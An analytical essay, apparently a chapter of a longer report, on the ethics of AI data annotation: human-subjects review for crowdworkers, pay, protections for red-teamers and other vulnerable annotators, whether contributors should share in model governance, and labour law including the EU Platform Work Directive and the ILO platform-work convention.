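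Developers otherwise set their own standards. DeepMind reported in 2022 that an ethics committee had reviewed the human studies behind Sparrow, an early chatbot. No large developer appears to have promised independent review of all its annotation work.

### When a crowdworker is a research subject

The hardest question is whether data is about a worker or only comes from her. In *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, Kaushik, Lipton and London (2022) answer it by looking at what researchers analyse.

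| What workers do | What the researchers study | Are the workers subjects? |
|---|---|---|
| Mark nouns and verbs to train a model | Language | No |
| Write seven truths and seven lies each | How lying varies with age and gender | Yes |
| Write questions, with one group paid extra to fool a model | How the incentive changes workers' behaviour | Yes |
| Provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies | The chatbot | Probably not |

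Their argument that ordinary labellers are not subjects has four steps:

1. How we classify a task should depend on what it involves, whoever does it.
2. Researchers often label data themselves.
3. When they do, they are not experimenting on themselves.
4. So a crowdworker who does the same labelling is not a subject either, but an extra pair of hands on the research team.

They add that if supplying information were enough to make someone a subject, every laboratory assistant would be one.

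The argument works well when annotators label nouns and verbs or apply a company's rulebook, because a researcher's labels would do just as well. It is weaker when the developer wants the annotators' own judgment, such as which reply people in Cairo find insulting, because a researcher in California can't supply that. Under the University of Washington's guidance, questions about what someone thinks usually count as being about that person.

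Universities disagree about which studies fall under human-subjects rules. Whittier College's board suggests that interviews about things or policies may not involve human subjects, while Loyola University's board counts almost any interaction that produces publishable data as human-subjects research. *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (2021) reports that New York University's board treated the building of crowdsourced language datasets, including experiments on how to collect the data, as exempt from its oversight.

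Kaushik and colleagues also found a loophole that may let two teams avoid the ethics review a single team would need for the same work. The first team pays workers to write sentences, trains a model on them and releases the data with the names removed. The second team uses the data to study the workers, as one later group did when it trained models to predict which worker had written which text. The first team may not need approval because it doesn't study the workers, and the second may not need it because it never deals with them or knows who they are.

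The loophole is most worrying for red-team data. Someone could use a released collection of attacks to work out which testers were best at writing racist abuse, without any board having checked how the first team treated those testers. Kaushik and colleagues would extend the Common Rule to researchers who release such data. They also want boards to look at related projects together, so that a team can't avoid review by splitting its study in two.

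They argue that employment and workplace-safety law is the right protection for everyone else. This is reasonable only if that law covers annotators, many of whom are independent contractors.

### Why fair pay may not be enough

Shmueli, Fell and colleagues (2021) argued in *Beyond Fair Pay* that paying crowdworkers at least the minimum wage does not settle the ethical questions, contrary to a common view among language researchers. Instructors at Carnegie Mellon University, for instance, used slides stating that paid labelling did not need an ethics board's approval. The team searched 6,776 papers from three leading conferences between 2015 and 2020 and found 703 that used crowdworkers. Of these, 122 discussed pay and only 14 mentioned ethics review. Some of the others may have had an unreported review, but the gap suggests few researchers thought it important.

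Shmueli and colleagues point out that people can be paid and still be research subjects, as volunteers in drug trials often are. Payment also doesn't prevent every harm. In 2000 the Linguistic Data Consortium, which builds language datasets, had to arrange stress relief for people annotating broadcast news after they reported irritation and nightmares about the task.

Pay also does not reduce the risk to workers' privacy. Marking nouns reveals little about a worker, but deciding what counts as hate speech can reveal her politics, and writing a story can reveal much more. Even anonymous workers may be easy to identify. Amazon used the same identifier for a worker's Mechanical Turk account and her other Amazon activity, so searching for it online could turn up product reviews she had written. Shmueli and colleagues therefore count the identifier as private information that requires at least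 an initial review. The New York University project collected those identifiers and stored them securely, but its board still considered the work exempt.

Their position was narrower than the claim that crowdworkers in general are human subjects, which both Kaushik and colleagues and the *Ethics Whitepaper* (2024), a guide to ethical research on language models, attribute to them. They called the question a grey area and warned that requiring review for all crowdwork could discourage university research and give an advantage to companies, which face fewer checks. Their main advice was to consider the risks to workers whether or not a review board has to. That advice is sound even if Kaushik and colleagues are right about who counts as a subject, because red-teaming can give workers nightmares whether or not they legally count as human subjects.

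### Paying too much and paying too little

Research ethicists often worry that high pay will tempt people into danger. The Belmont Report distinguishes coercion, which uses a threat, from undue influence, which uses an excessive or improper reward, and adds that an ordinary payment can become undue influence if the person is especially vulnerable. Critics of exploitation worry instead that a desperate person will accept too little. A vendor that cut a refugee's pay from $20 an hour to $4 to avoid tempting her would reduce the risk of undue influence but increase the risk of exploitation.

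A limit on risk can address both. Suppose a red-team project lasts 80 hours and pays $20 an hour more than the annotator's usual work. It carries a 10 per cent chance of lasting distress, which she would pay $20,000 to avoid. The extra money, less the expected cost of the distress, is then worth:

$$20 - \frac{0.10 \times 20{,}000}{80} = -5 \text{ dollars an hour}$$

If the high pay leads her to skim the warning and assume the risk is 2 per cent, she will think she is gaining $15 an hour when she is actually losing $5. If the vendor may offer only work with a risk of 2 per cent or less, her mistake no longer matters, because she does gain at least $15. Doubling the premium to $40 would then raise her gain to at least $35 without exposing her to more risk.

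The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel has argued that money can't unduly induce someone to join a study whose risks are already reasonable. Ethics boards can apply this idea by judging the risks before they consider the payment. Under American guidance, they should not count payment as a benefit that offsets risk.

Experiments suggest that money distorts judgment less than ethicists feared. In two randomised trials reported in 2021, Scott Halpern and colleagues found no evidence that larger payments made patients less sensitive to a study's risks. But high pay can encourage people to conceal information. In a 2004 survey of pharmacy students, John Bentley and Paul Thacker found that larger payments made people more willing to hide activities that the study's rules restricted. An annotator might likewise hide a history of trauma to keep a well-paid job.

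Nobody has measured the risk of red-teaming well enough to enforce a limit of 2 per cent. A vendor could start by limiting daily hours and exposure to the most graphic material, monitor how workers are coping, and tighten the limits if they report distress. It would also have to remember that a risk may be low on average but high for a particular person.

### Displaced people hired for cheap labels

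Developers can use the Belmont selection test without being legally bound by it. In their 2023 survey of problems with RLHF, Stephen Casper and colleagues applied the test to the people who provide feedback.

Suppose a vendor hires people in a refugee camp at $2 an hour. If it needs Dinka speakers and many live there, its reason for choosing the camp is connected with the task. But if the job is ranking English travel tips, and the vendor chose the camp because its residents can't ask for more, it has chosen them for their compromised position. One test is whether the vendor would still recruit there if it had to pay what it pays elsewhere.

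If the vendor fails the test, raising pay is a better remedy than leaving, because ranking travel tips is harmless and the residents may badly want the income. The Belmont commission was mainly concerned with people who bore the dangers of research while others got the benefits.

The order of recruitment matters more if the job involves images of torture. The vendor should first offer the work to people who can refuse it without losing their only income, perhaps city office staff who have other tasks available. Hiring camp residents would be easier to justify if the images came from their own conflict and only they could interpret them.

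The Helsinki conditions are too strict for ordinary annotation. Residents of the camp have no particular need for a better English chatbot, so applying the conditions literally would deny them a harmless job. The main benefit of medical research is supposed to be knowledge or treatment, whereas people take a job for the wage. The conditions make more sense for dangerous work, or when a developer recruits people by promising that their community will benefit. Dalal and colleagues warn that such projects often show participants demeaning AI-generated content about their own group.

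### A red-teamer with past trauma

Suppose a woman who once escaped a violent partner applies to test how a chatbot responds to abusers. She has savings and could easily refuse the work, so she is hardly vulnerable in the Common Rule's sense. But she may be more likely than other testers to have flashbacks, and Hurst's definition covers that kind of added risk.

Rejecting her would be crude. Her trauma might make domestic abuse unbearable to write about without affecting her ability to test questions about explosives. She may also recognise threats that other testers would miss, such as a message that sounds affectionate but tells the victim she is being watched. If vendors turned away everyone with such experience, the model could become less safe for people who are being abused.

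The vendor doesn't need her medical history. It could let every tester stop without losing pay and privately rule out some topics in advance, without giving a reason.

### A specialist doctor

A hospital doctor who checks a chatbot's medical answers for $150 an hour seems to need no special protection. She understands the material and can live without the extra money, so even $300 an hour would probably not tempt her to agree to anything unreasonable.

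A doctor who moves abroad and has to wait for a licence to practise may come to depend on a data-labelling platform for her rent. Her education doesn't protect her if the vendor suspends her account. Her case shows why the Helsinki declaration bases vulnerability on a person's circumstances rather than a fixed list of groups.

The doctor may also become a research subject when a poorer annotator would not. If university researchers ask her to diagnose 50 invented patients and compare her score with the model's, they are studying her performance. The main risk is to her reputation, since an employer might see that she missed a cancer the model found. Under the Common Rule, this risk could count against an exemption if the researchers kept her name with her answers. They could reduce it by removing names and publishing only group averages.

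### Is protection paternalistic?

Many annotators would resent being called vulnerable. They are adults who have weighed the work against their other options, and they may know more about those options than an ethics committee does. The label can also cost them money. If a vendor had to provide counselling only for displaced workers, at a cost of $2 per hour worked, it could save that money by hiring other people.

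The Belmont commission faced the same difficulty with prisoners. Respecting them seemed to mean letting them volunteer for research, but prison conditions could subtly pressure them to say yes. The commission called this a dilemma and did not claim that either answer was always right.

Attaching protections to tasks would avoid much of the problem. If everyone who sees graphic material gets counselling, shorter shifts and the right to stop, the vendor saves nothing by not hiring refugees, and nobody has to disclose a trauma or be classed as vulnerable. The safeguards would still raise the cost of the work, so a developer might buy fewer labels or use a model to produce them. Some people would then lose jobs they wanted. That loss is easier to justify for work that causes nightmares than for ranking recipes, which is a reason to keep the strictest rules for the most harmful tasks.

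These protections also differ in how far they override people's choices. A right to stop gives the annotator more control, while a selection rule mainly limits the vendor. A ceiling on risk is partly paternalistic, because it prevents an adult from accepting a dangerous job for pay she finds acceptable. Construction and mining have similar limits. One reason for these limits is that competition for jobs can push workers to accept dangers that most of them would rather refuse. Another is that employers usually know more about the dangers than applicants do. Neither reason applies strongly to an experienced trauma psychiatrist who chooses to test a chatbot for a few hours a week, so a vendor could reasonably let her do work that it would not offer to someone who needed the money.

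## Do contributors have a claim to help govern the model?

Shorter shifts and a right to stop protect annotators while they work, but the developer still decides how the model behaves. Whether annotators should share in that decision depends partly on why the developer asks them to choose between two answers. The developer may want them to pick the answer its own staff would give, or to provide evidence about something the staff don't know. Coyne adds a third role, in which annotators have the authority to decide for themselves how the model should answer.

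### One disputed label

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a joke about a religious leader. Reply A is a mild joke and reply B is a polite refusal. Of 100 annotators, 60 prefer A and 40 prefer B.

If the annotators are there to extend the staff's judgment, the developer should hire people who tend to agree with its staff and ask them which reply best fits company policy. If the staff prefer reply B, they can overrule all 60 annotators.

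If the developer wants evidence about what the public finds offensive, it needs a cross-section of the public, or people who know the public well, and it should ask them whether most people would find the joke offensive. If the annotators favor response A over response B by 60–40, that split is the finding, and recording only that A won would discard much of what the developer wanted to learn. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a scoring model that matched the split would put A ahead by only ln(60/40), or about 0.41, while one trained only on A's win would keep widening the gap. For evidence about facts, the developer needs different people. One pharmacist may know more about the safe dose of a drug than the other 99 annotators together.

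If the annotators have authority, their preference counts because of whom they represent, much as a legislator's vote does. They don't need to show that the joke is harmless or that most people would like it. The developer should choose annotators at random, ask them whether the chatbot should be able to tell the joke, and accept the answer even if its staff dislike it. Dismissing annotators for disagreeing would defeat the purpose. Majority rule is the usual way to settle such a vote, but if most of the 40 belong to the religion in question, there is a case for giving their votes extra weight.

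Annotators have a say of their own only if they have authority, and Coyne doubts that a lone annotator could have it. A group might, if it were a random or representative sample of the population and, probably, if the developer agreed to be bound by its decisions. But someone chosen by lot would have a say as a member of the public, and a year of labelling would not strengthen her claim. Vendors recruit ordinary annotators because they accept low wages or have strong credentials, so such a workforce would not be representative.

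Relying on the developer's consent raises a further difficulty, because the developer also writes the questions and decides how to combine the answers. Coyne compares a consenting developer to a government that creates an independent agency and then leaves it alone. But a statute usually protects such an agency, and if a developer can dissolve its panel after an unwelcome vote, the panel is only advisory. American legislators might struggle to make such panels binding. Frazier (2026) warns in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* that regulating the contents of the documents that set a model's values raises free-speech problems under the First Amendment.

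### What developers have asked for

OpenAI's InstructGPT project used annotators to extend its researchers' judgment. It preferred applicants who agreed with the researchers and treated 75 per cent agreement as a flexible cut-off. In 2022, by contrast, Anthropic let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement, so Coyne classes the project as gathering evidence. He puts DeepMind's Sparrow chatbot in the same group because its annotators judged whether replies had broken particular rules.

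Coyne's clearest example of authority is jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022. Their system predicts how each annotator would judge a comment, then lets the builder of a toxicity filter choose which groups decide and in what proportions. Coyne counts this as authority because Gordon's team presents it as a choice about whose view should prevail. But the builder picks the jury, and the jurors are simulations, so the annotators gain no lasting power.

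Projects also undermine these roles by mixing them. Anthropic discussed hard cases with its crowdworkers in a chat channel, which weakened the independent judgment it was paying for. OpenAI told annotators to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying whose idea of harm to apply. One annotator might follow company policy, another her own conscience and a third her neighbours' views, and the scoring model would treat all three as answers to the same question.

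Coyne would let annotators and the public decide only some questions. He would leave a chatbot's tone mainly to the developer, which has a legitimate interest in how its product speaks. He reserves binding public input for political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 American election or refuse to answer. He also warns that if authority is spread widely and a model harms someone, it may be unclear who is responsible.

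### Making the model, living with it and knowing its faults

Annotators' role in making the model is one argument for giving them a say in governing it, but people who make things don't usually govern them. The builders of a hospital, for example, have no vote on its visiting hours. Authors are a partial exception, because in many countries they can object to a damaging distortion of their work even after selling the copyright. An annotator who wrote sample answers for a suicide helpline might likewise object if the developer used them to train a chatbot that exploits lonely people. That is a reason to let her refuse certain uses of her own work, but it doesn't entitle her to decide how the model discusses elections.

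Annotators can also appeal to the all-affected principle, the idea in political theory that people should have a say in decisions that affect their interests. Decisions about tasks and disturbing content affect annotators directly, so the principle supports giving them a say over their working conditions. Once the model is on sale, though, it affects them much as it affects everyone else. If 10,000 annotators and 100 million users had one vote each, the annotators would hold 0.01 per cent of the votes. The principle would also cover people who never use the model, such as a job applicant whose CV it sorts.

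This argument is stronger for contributing communities, because some decisions affect them far more than other people. Quechua has roughly 8 million speakers among the world's 8 billion people, so a random panel of 1,000 would include one on average. The other 999 members would outvote that speaker on whether a Quechua reply sounds courteous, even though they couldn't tell. A separate panel of Quechua speakers would be fairer, and an annotator who spoke Quechua would be eligible because she spoke the language, whether or not she had worked on the model.

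The last argument is that annotators know the model's faults. A red-teamer may have learned over several weeks that a chatbot gives dangerous advice whenever the request is part of a story. A developer that ignored her would be foolish and perhaps reckless. But in Coyne's terms she is supplying evidence. A ship's engineer who reports a crack in the hull should get a hearing and an answer, but the captain still decides whether to sail. Her knowledge therefore justifies giving her a way to reach the developer without going through the vendor, and protection from reprisals if the news is unwelcome. However, she can't tell from a few hundred conversations how often the fault occurs among millions.

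None of these arguments shows that annotators should overrule users. Suppose 70 per cent of annotators want the model to refuse the religious joke, but only 40 per cent of users do. A binding vote of annotators would impose a refusal that most users don't want.

However, this is a poor defence of the current arrangement, because a developer's staff are fewer than its annotators and have no better mandate. Abiri (2026) points out in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* that Claude is available in dozens of countries, but a team in San Francisco determined its values. In a survey of 51,993 Americans that Anthropic (2026) published, only 15 per cent said they trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, compared with 20 per cent who trusted the federal government and 43 per cent who trusted independent experts.

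*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would reflect humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. Such an assembly could call annotators as witnesses, which would use their knowledge without giving them extra votes.

### Feedback in return for a stake

Huang and Siddarth (2023), in *Generative AI and the Digital Commons*, proposed that people who supply feedback data should receive ownership or governance rights in return. They noted that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had expressed interest in giving credits to people whose feedback improved ChatGPT, and they suggested going further by giving those people some form of shares in the model. Shares could carry votes, unlike credits, which only discount the use of a chatbot.

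Huang and Siddarth's proposal also covers groups. People with special expertise could supply training data together. Organisations with sensitive records, such as those used in medical diagnosis, could manage access on behalf of the people the records describe. A group of artists could train an image model, govern it jointly and sell its use. Huang and Siddarth left the details to further research.

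Contributor governance is most workable for the artists, because they control something scarce, are few enough to meet, and would own the model from the start. When millions of people supply feedback on a company's model, the outcome depends on how the company counts votes. Suppose 1,000 annotators rate 20,000 answers each, and a million users rate ten each. The annotators would have two-thirds of the votes if each rating counted as one, but only about 0.1% if each person had one vote.

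| Voting rule | Annotators' share of the votes |
|---|---|
| One vote per rating | 67% |
| Votes equal to the square root of a person's ratings | 4% |
| One vote per person | 0.1% |

Giving votes in proportion to ratings would favor whoever had the most time or money, and a lobby group could pay people to rate answers until it had a majority. Under the square-root rule, each extra vote requires more ratings, but people can gain votes by splitting their ratings across accounts. Someone with 10,000 ratings would get 100 votes with one account and 1,000 votes with the ratings spread evenly over 100 accounts. One vote per person avoids favoring those with more time or money, but it leaves annotators with almost no influence.

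Ownership could also conflict with good governance. If a chatbot earns more by flattering its users, annotators who hold shares in it have a reason to vote for flattery. A developer that wants their honest judgment about safety might do better to give them a say without a financial stake.

### From consultation to a vote

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, an expert on urban planning, ranked forms of citizen participation by how much power they gave people. She classed consultation as tokenism when nothing guaranteed that officials would act on what people said. The powers a developer could give its contributors could be ranked in a similar way.

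Consultation is the weakest way to give contributors a say in governing the model. Developers already use it, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it ran a survey about its rules for models. A duty to publish reasons adds some pressure, because a company must explain why it rejected suggestions. OpenAI also explained what it rejected, but it did so voluntarily.

A stronger form of control is the power to refuse certain uses. Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster, has that power over its recordings because it still holds them and decides on each request. Annotators hand over their labels immediately, so they would need a contract clause that grants the power and says how many objections are enough to block a use. If one objection were enough, a single annotator out of 10,000 could block a military contract for everyone. Letting each annotator withdraw only her own labels wouldn't stop the developer from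 going ahead without them. Requiring 60 per cent to object would avoid both problems, but someone would have to organise the ballot.

Wikipedia's volunteer editors vote on candidates for some of the board seats at the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs the site. Editors often stay for years and can look up each other's work, whereas annotators come and go and may not know who else is on the project. If annotators chose one director on a board of nine, she could be outvoted, but she could also read internal documents and ask awkward questions. She would normally owe her legal duty to the company, which might prevent her from telling annotators what she had learned. Developers can create such seats. In 2023 Anthropic gave a trust the power to choose some of its directors, although the trustees don't represent contributors.

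From 2009, Facebook let users vote on changes to its policies, and the result was binding if 30 per cent of active users took part. In the last vote, in December 2012, about 669,000 people voted and 88 per cent of them opposed the changes, which included abolishing the votes. Facebook had about a billion users, so a binding result required some 300 million voters, and the company adopted the changes. A vote of annotators would have a much smaller electorate, but a developer could still avoid being bound by the result if it set the turnout threshold high enough.

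### Public-input exercises since 2023

In the best-known experiment, members of the American public wrote rules for a chatbot. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes how the company and the Collective Intelligence Project recruited about 1,000 adults, a sample roughly representative by age, gender, income and region. Participants voted on proposed rules or added their own on Polis, an online platform for public deliberation. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) explains how the researchers turned the results into a constitution and trained a model to follow it.

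The public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half and put more weight on impartiality and accessibility. The model trained on it showed less bias across nine social dimensions than the model trained on Anthropic's, and performed as well on language and reasoning. In March 2024 Anthropic reported that it had added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. That is a small result, but it means Abiri goes slightly too far in saying that the company's product side ignored the evidence. Abiri also complains that the 79-page constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 doesn't mention the exercise.

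For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four replies to each of between five and 20 prompts and explained their choices. This is close to ordinary preference labelling, but OpenAI used the rankings to test its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. A model applied the Spec to the same replies and agreed with participants about 80 per cent of the time. OpenAI acknowledged that this model's earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced how it read the Spec, so the figure may overstate how well the written rules match public opinion.

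The exercise changed some of the Spec's wording. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces one change, which clarified that models may write political content for a broad audience about any politician or party, as long as it isn't manipulative. Many participants also wanted models to tailor political messages to particular people, but OpenAI rejected this because of the risk of mass targeting. A large share supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI put off until it had better safeguards. Altman announced an erotica feature in October 2025, but Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) reports that the company was retreating from it by March 2026, after technical problems and a turn towards business customers. Public support does not seem to have decided OpenAI's position on erotica at any stage.

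OpenAI listed the small number of participants among the study's limits. How participants are chosen matters more than how many there are, since a random sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points however large the population is. But OpenAI required participants to read English, and about a third lived in the United States. Small groups are also hard to represent, because a sample of ten people from one minority would have a margin of about 31 points, too wide to show what that minority wants.

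OpenAI returned to the same participants' answers in January 2026. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released about 15,000 criteria, many in participants' own words, for good replies to 986 prompts. In a follow-up study of 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part before, participants preferred the reply that scored higher on these criteria a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

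The team also made a short version with up to four compatible criteria for each prompt, which can leave out disagreement. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to avoid religious commentary unless the user wanted it, and another was to include relevant Islamic context, but the short version contains neither. Hitzig and colleagues concede that the short version often reflects the dominant views in the group, and they offer the data as a tool for studying disagreement and measuring how models behave.

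Later exercises reached more people without giving them more power. Anthropic surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes, fears and views on what government should do, but the published results describe no change to Claude. The company has also interviewed 81,000 Claude users. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Meta recruited 15,000 people in five countries to provide preference labels in several languages. A larger sample gives a developer better evidence, but participants gain authority only if the developer agrees to follow the result. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a research survey, concludes that big developers have explored democratic control of alignment but have not meaningfully adopted it.

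### Token participation

Participation can make a decision look more legitimate than it is. Suppose a developer's staff have already decided that the chatbot will refuse religious jokes. The staff survey 1,000 people using prompts the staff chose, publicise the answers that support the refusal and set aside the rest. When users complain, the developer can say that it consulted the public. Coyne calls this responsibility laundering, because the developer appears to share responsibility while keeping control.

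OpenAI's 2025 exercise had some of these features. The company chose the prompts, decided on changes in internal reviews and did not check the final proposals with participants. It was less likely to change more fundamental rules. In March 2026 OpenAI wrote that such exercises would "help keep humanity in control" of AI, which is too much to expect from surveys that a company is free to disregard. But it also published the data, listed what it had rejected and admitted that a largely automated process might not offer enough legitimacy, which a company that only wanted cover would have had little reason to do.

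Defenders of limited exercises can reply that these exercises give critics useful evidence. Abiri's best evidence that the public would choose different rules comes from Anthropic's own experiment. Written rules also help because, as *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues, outsiders can read and dispute them more easily than thousands of crowdworkers' choices.

Another reply is that a single exercise is only a start. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that citizens repeatedly draft, test, criticise and revise a constitution for sovereign AI models, which countries develop for their own public purposes. Testing each draft would also help with the worry that citizens might write rules that work badly. The proposal suits a public body better than a private company, because customers don't elect a company and can't vote it out.

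Repeated consultation doesn't help if the company does what it had already planned after every round. To guard against that, a developer could commit in advance, for example, to adopt any change that 60 per cent of a random panel supports, unless it publishes a specific legal or safety reason for refusing within 90 days. If the panel then approved 20 changes and the developer blocked 18, everyone could see how little influence the panel had. Annotators could suggest questions for the panel based on faults they had seen, including questions the developer would rather not ask.

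## Labour law and collective bargaining

A union could give annotators power that doesn't depend on a developer's goodwill, because its members can refuse to work. Many advocates for annotators think unions are the right remedy and regard benefit sharing as a distraction. In their view, annotators are workers rather than donors. They sell their time and follow instructions, so they need secure jobs, higher pay and safe conditions, and a union to defend them. If they also want a share of the profits, they can bargain for one.

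Labour law already deals with the problems annotators report most often. American law, for example, generally counts the time an employee must spend at her computer waiting for tasks as work. An employee who earns $15 an hour and waits eight unpaid hours a week would receive another $120 a week, or $6,000 over 50 weeks, whether or not the model succeeded. Workers can also seek compensation for injuries. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to more than 11,000 American moderators who said the work had harmed their mental health. That was about $4,600 each before legal fees, and people with a diagnosis could receive more. A royalty based on hours worked would have paid most to those who had worked longest, even if others were more seriously ill.

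Treating annotators as business partners could also weaken their claim to be employees. American courts consider a worker's chance of profit or loss when they decide whether she is an employee or runs her own business. A small royalty would rarely decide the question, but a vendor that already calls its annotators independent could cite the royalty as further evidence. Paying the royalty under an employment contract would reduce that risk.

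Unions can win a share of later earnings when their members want one. American film actors gained payments for television showings of their films after a strike in 1960, and in 2023 screenwriters won a bonus for streaming programmes that attract large audiences. Both groups could stop production until the studios agreed, so they did not have to prove that everyone who contributes to a film deserves a royalty. Someone who thinks developers owe data workers only fair wages and labour rights can accept such a deal as the result of fair bargaining.

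### What bargaining misses

Actors return to the same few studios throughout their careers, and a film's credits record who worked on it. An annotator may spend six weeks on a project with a code name and never work for that developer again. If the developer finds a profitable use for her labels five years later, she has no work to withhold. Current union members may also prefer a raise to payments for people who have left.

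Contributing communities have even less to bargain with, because most of their members don't work for the developer. Villagers who volunteer to record stories can refuse to record more, but they have no wages to strike over. Their interests may also conflict with a union's. For example, annotators might want more recording work in a language whose speakers would rather keep certain songs private.

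If independent contractors agree among themselves to refuse work below $20 an hour, competition law may treat them as small businesses fixing a price. In 2022 the European Commission issued guidelines that let many self-employed people bargain collectively, including those who work through platforms. American contractors have no such general protection, and federal law doesn't give them an employee's right to organise.

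### Who owes what across three countries

Suppose a developer in California commissions a task, a vendor in Ireland recruits for it and an annotator in Nairobi does the work. The fairest way to divide responsibility is by what each company controls. The vendor sets the annotator's hours and pays her, so it should owe her wages, sick pay and proper records. The developer chooses the material, the deadline and the price, so it should make the task reasonably safe and pay the vendor enough to obey the law. If lawful wages, insurance and counselling cost $7 an hour and the developer pays $6, a vendor that obeys the law loses $1 for every hour worked.

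Neither duty helps much if the vendor has no money left. A vendor that underpaid 500 people by $400 each would owe them $200,000, and if it closed, they might recover nothing. Joint liability would let them claim the money from the developer. Developers can reasonably object to paying for another company's misconduct, but unlike annotators, they can protect themselves by demanding a deposit or insurance from the vendor.

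German food delivery has a similar problem. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, support a ban on subcontracting by delivery platforms, and the Bundesrat, Germany's upper house, has suggested requiring the platforms to employ riders directly. Germany banned subcontracting in meat processing in 2021. A ban would be harder to apply to annotation, because Germany can't easily regulate who employs people in Nairobi.

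### The EU Platform Work Directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to platform work done in the EU, wherever the platform is based. It covers an annotator in Lyon who works for an American platform, but not her colleague in Nairobi on the same project. The directive is also limited to companies that use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. An outsourcing office run entirely by human supervisors might fall outside it, though staff there usually already have employment contracts.

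*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026), by Lena Simet and Anna Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch, explains the main changes in EU law on platform work. If a platform controls someone's work, the law presumes that person is an employee unless the company proves otherwise. Only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss a worker. Platforms must also consult workers' representatives before changing their systems and give workers a private channel to talk to each other, which would be especially useful to annotators who never meet.

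Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. All but four missed the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). The four were Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*). Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft by the day before the deadline.

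An annotator in Berlin can't normally enforce a directive against a private company until Germany passes its own law. The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments that miss the deadline, but this takes time. In 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for its delay in passing a whistle-blower law due in 2021. Meanwhile, existing law offers some protection. In August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for using automated systems to remove drivers.

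### The international convention

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency in which governments, employers and unions all vote, adopted its first treaty on platform work on 12 June 2026, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions. The treaty, the *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), applies to online work and to the self-employed. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) lists data labelling and content moderation among the jobs the treaty covers.

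Several provisions address annotators' complaints. If an automated system suspended a worker's account, she could ask for a written explanation and a review, with some human involvement. She could also leave work that she reasonably believed was an imminent and serious danger to her health "without suffering undue consequences". De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, reads this as protecting online workers from having to continue with harmful content. De Stefano advised the workers' side during the negotiations. A platform could reply that one disturbing conversation is not an imminent danger. National laws would need to settle whether the right covers harm that builds up over weeks.

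The main compromise was over pay. The guarantee of at least the minimum wage applies only to employees, and governments need only consider extending it to the self-employed. Jeffrey Vogt, a lawyer at the Solidarity Center, a labour-rights organisation, expects unions to fight for that extension country by country. A Kenyan annotator whom a court recognised as an employee would therefore gain a right to the minimum wage, while one who remained a contractor might gain only clearer information about her pay.

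The treaty is also unclear about developers. It requires governments to divide responsibilities between platforms and intermediaries. In a typical annotation project, the vendor runs the platform and the developer is the client. The treaty gives clients no specific duties. A government could assign them some under the safety provisions, which mention "other relevant actors", but it doesn't have to.

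The treaty did not bind anyone in December 2026. It takes effect a year after two countries register their ratifications, so the earliest possible date was June 2027. A country that ratifies it may exclude limited categories of platforms or workers if the country faces serious difficulties, and a government that wanted to attract data work might try to exclude that work. The United States, where many of the largest vendors have their headquarters, voted against the treaty.

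### Duties on the buyer

The EU's due-diligence directive could reach developers more directly, because it requires large companies to look for and address human rights abuses among their suppliers. As adopted in 2024, it would have applied to EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover. EU negotiators agreed in December 2025 to raise the thresholds to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion. Foreign companies must comply if their turnover within the EU exceeds €1.5 billion, whatever their headcount.

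Google and Microsoft are large enough for the reduced law to cover them, but it excludes an American developer with European sales of €1.2 billion, which the original law would have covered. Companies don't have to comply until July 2029. The negotiators also dropped a common EU rule on when victims can sue, so a Kenyan annotator's chance of compensation will depend on which country's law applies.

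Until then, the main constraints on buyers are voluntary. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that large technology companies founded in 2016, has finished two tools for buyers of annotation work. Its *Responsible AI Starts with the Data Supply Chain* says that one helps companies ask vendors how they treat workers, and the other lists what companies should monitor and publish. DeepMind worked with the group in 2022 on guidance that included paying at least a local living wage. A developer that filled in the second tool every year would give researchers much of the information on pay and conditions that they now lack.

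Google's supplier code requires vendors to obey wage laws and respect workers' right to organise. But a code is a promise between companies, and an annotator usually can't sue when a vendor breaks it. The developer can also withdraw its standards. From 2019 Google required many American suppliers to pay at least $15 an hour and provide health insurance, but it dropped the requirement in 2024. Earlier that year a federal labour board had ruled that Google was a joint employer of some contract staff and had to bargain with their union. Such rulings are more likely when a company sets wages for its suppliers' workers, so the law can discourage companies from adopting the standards a good code should contain.

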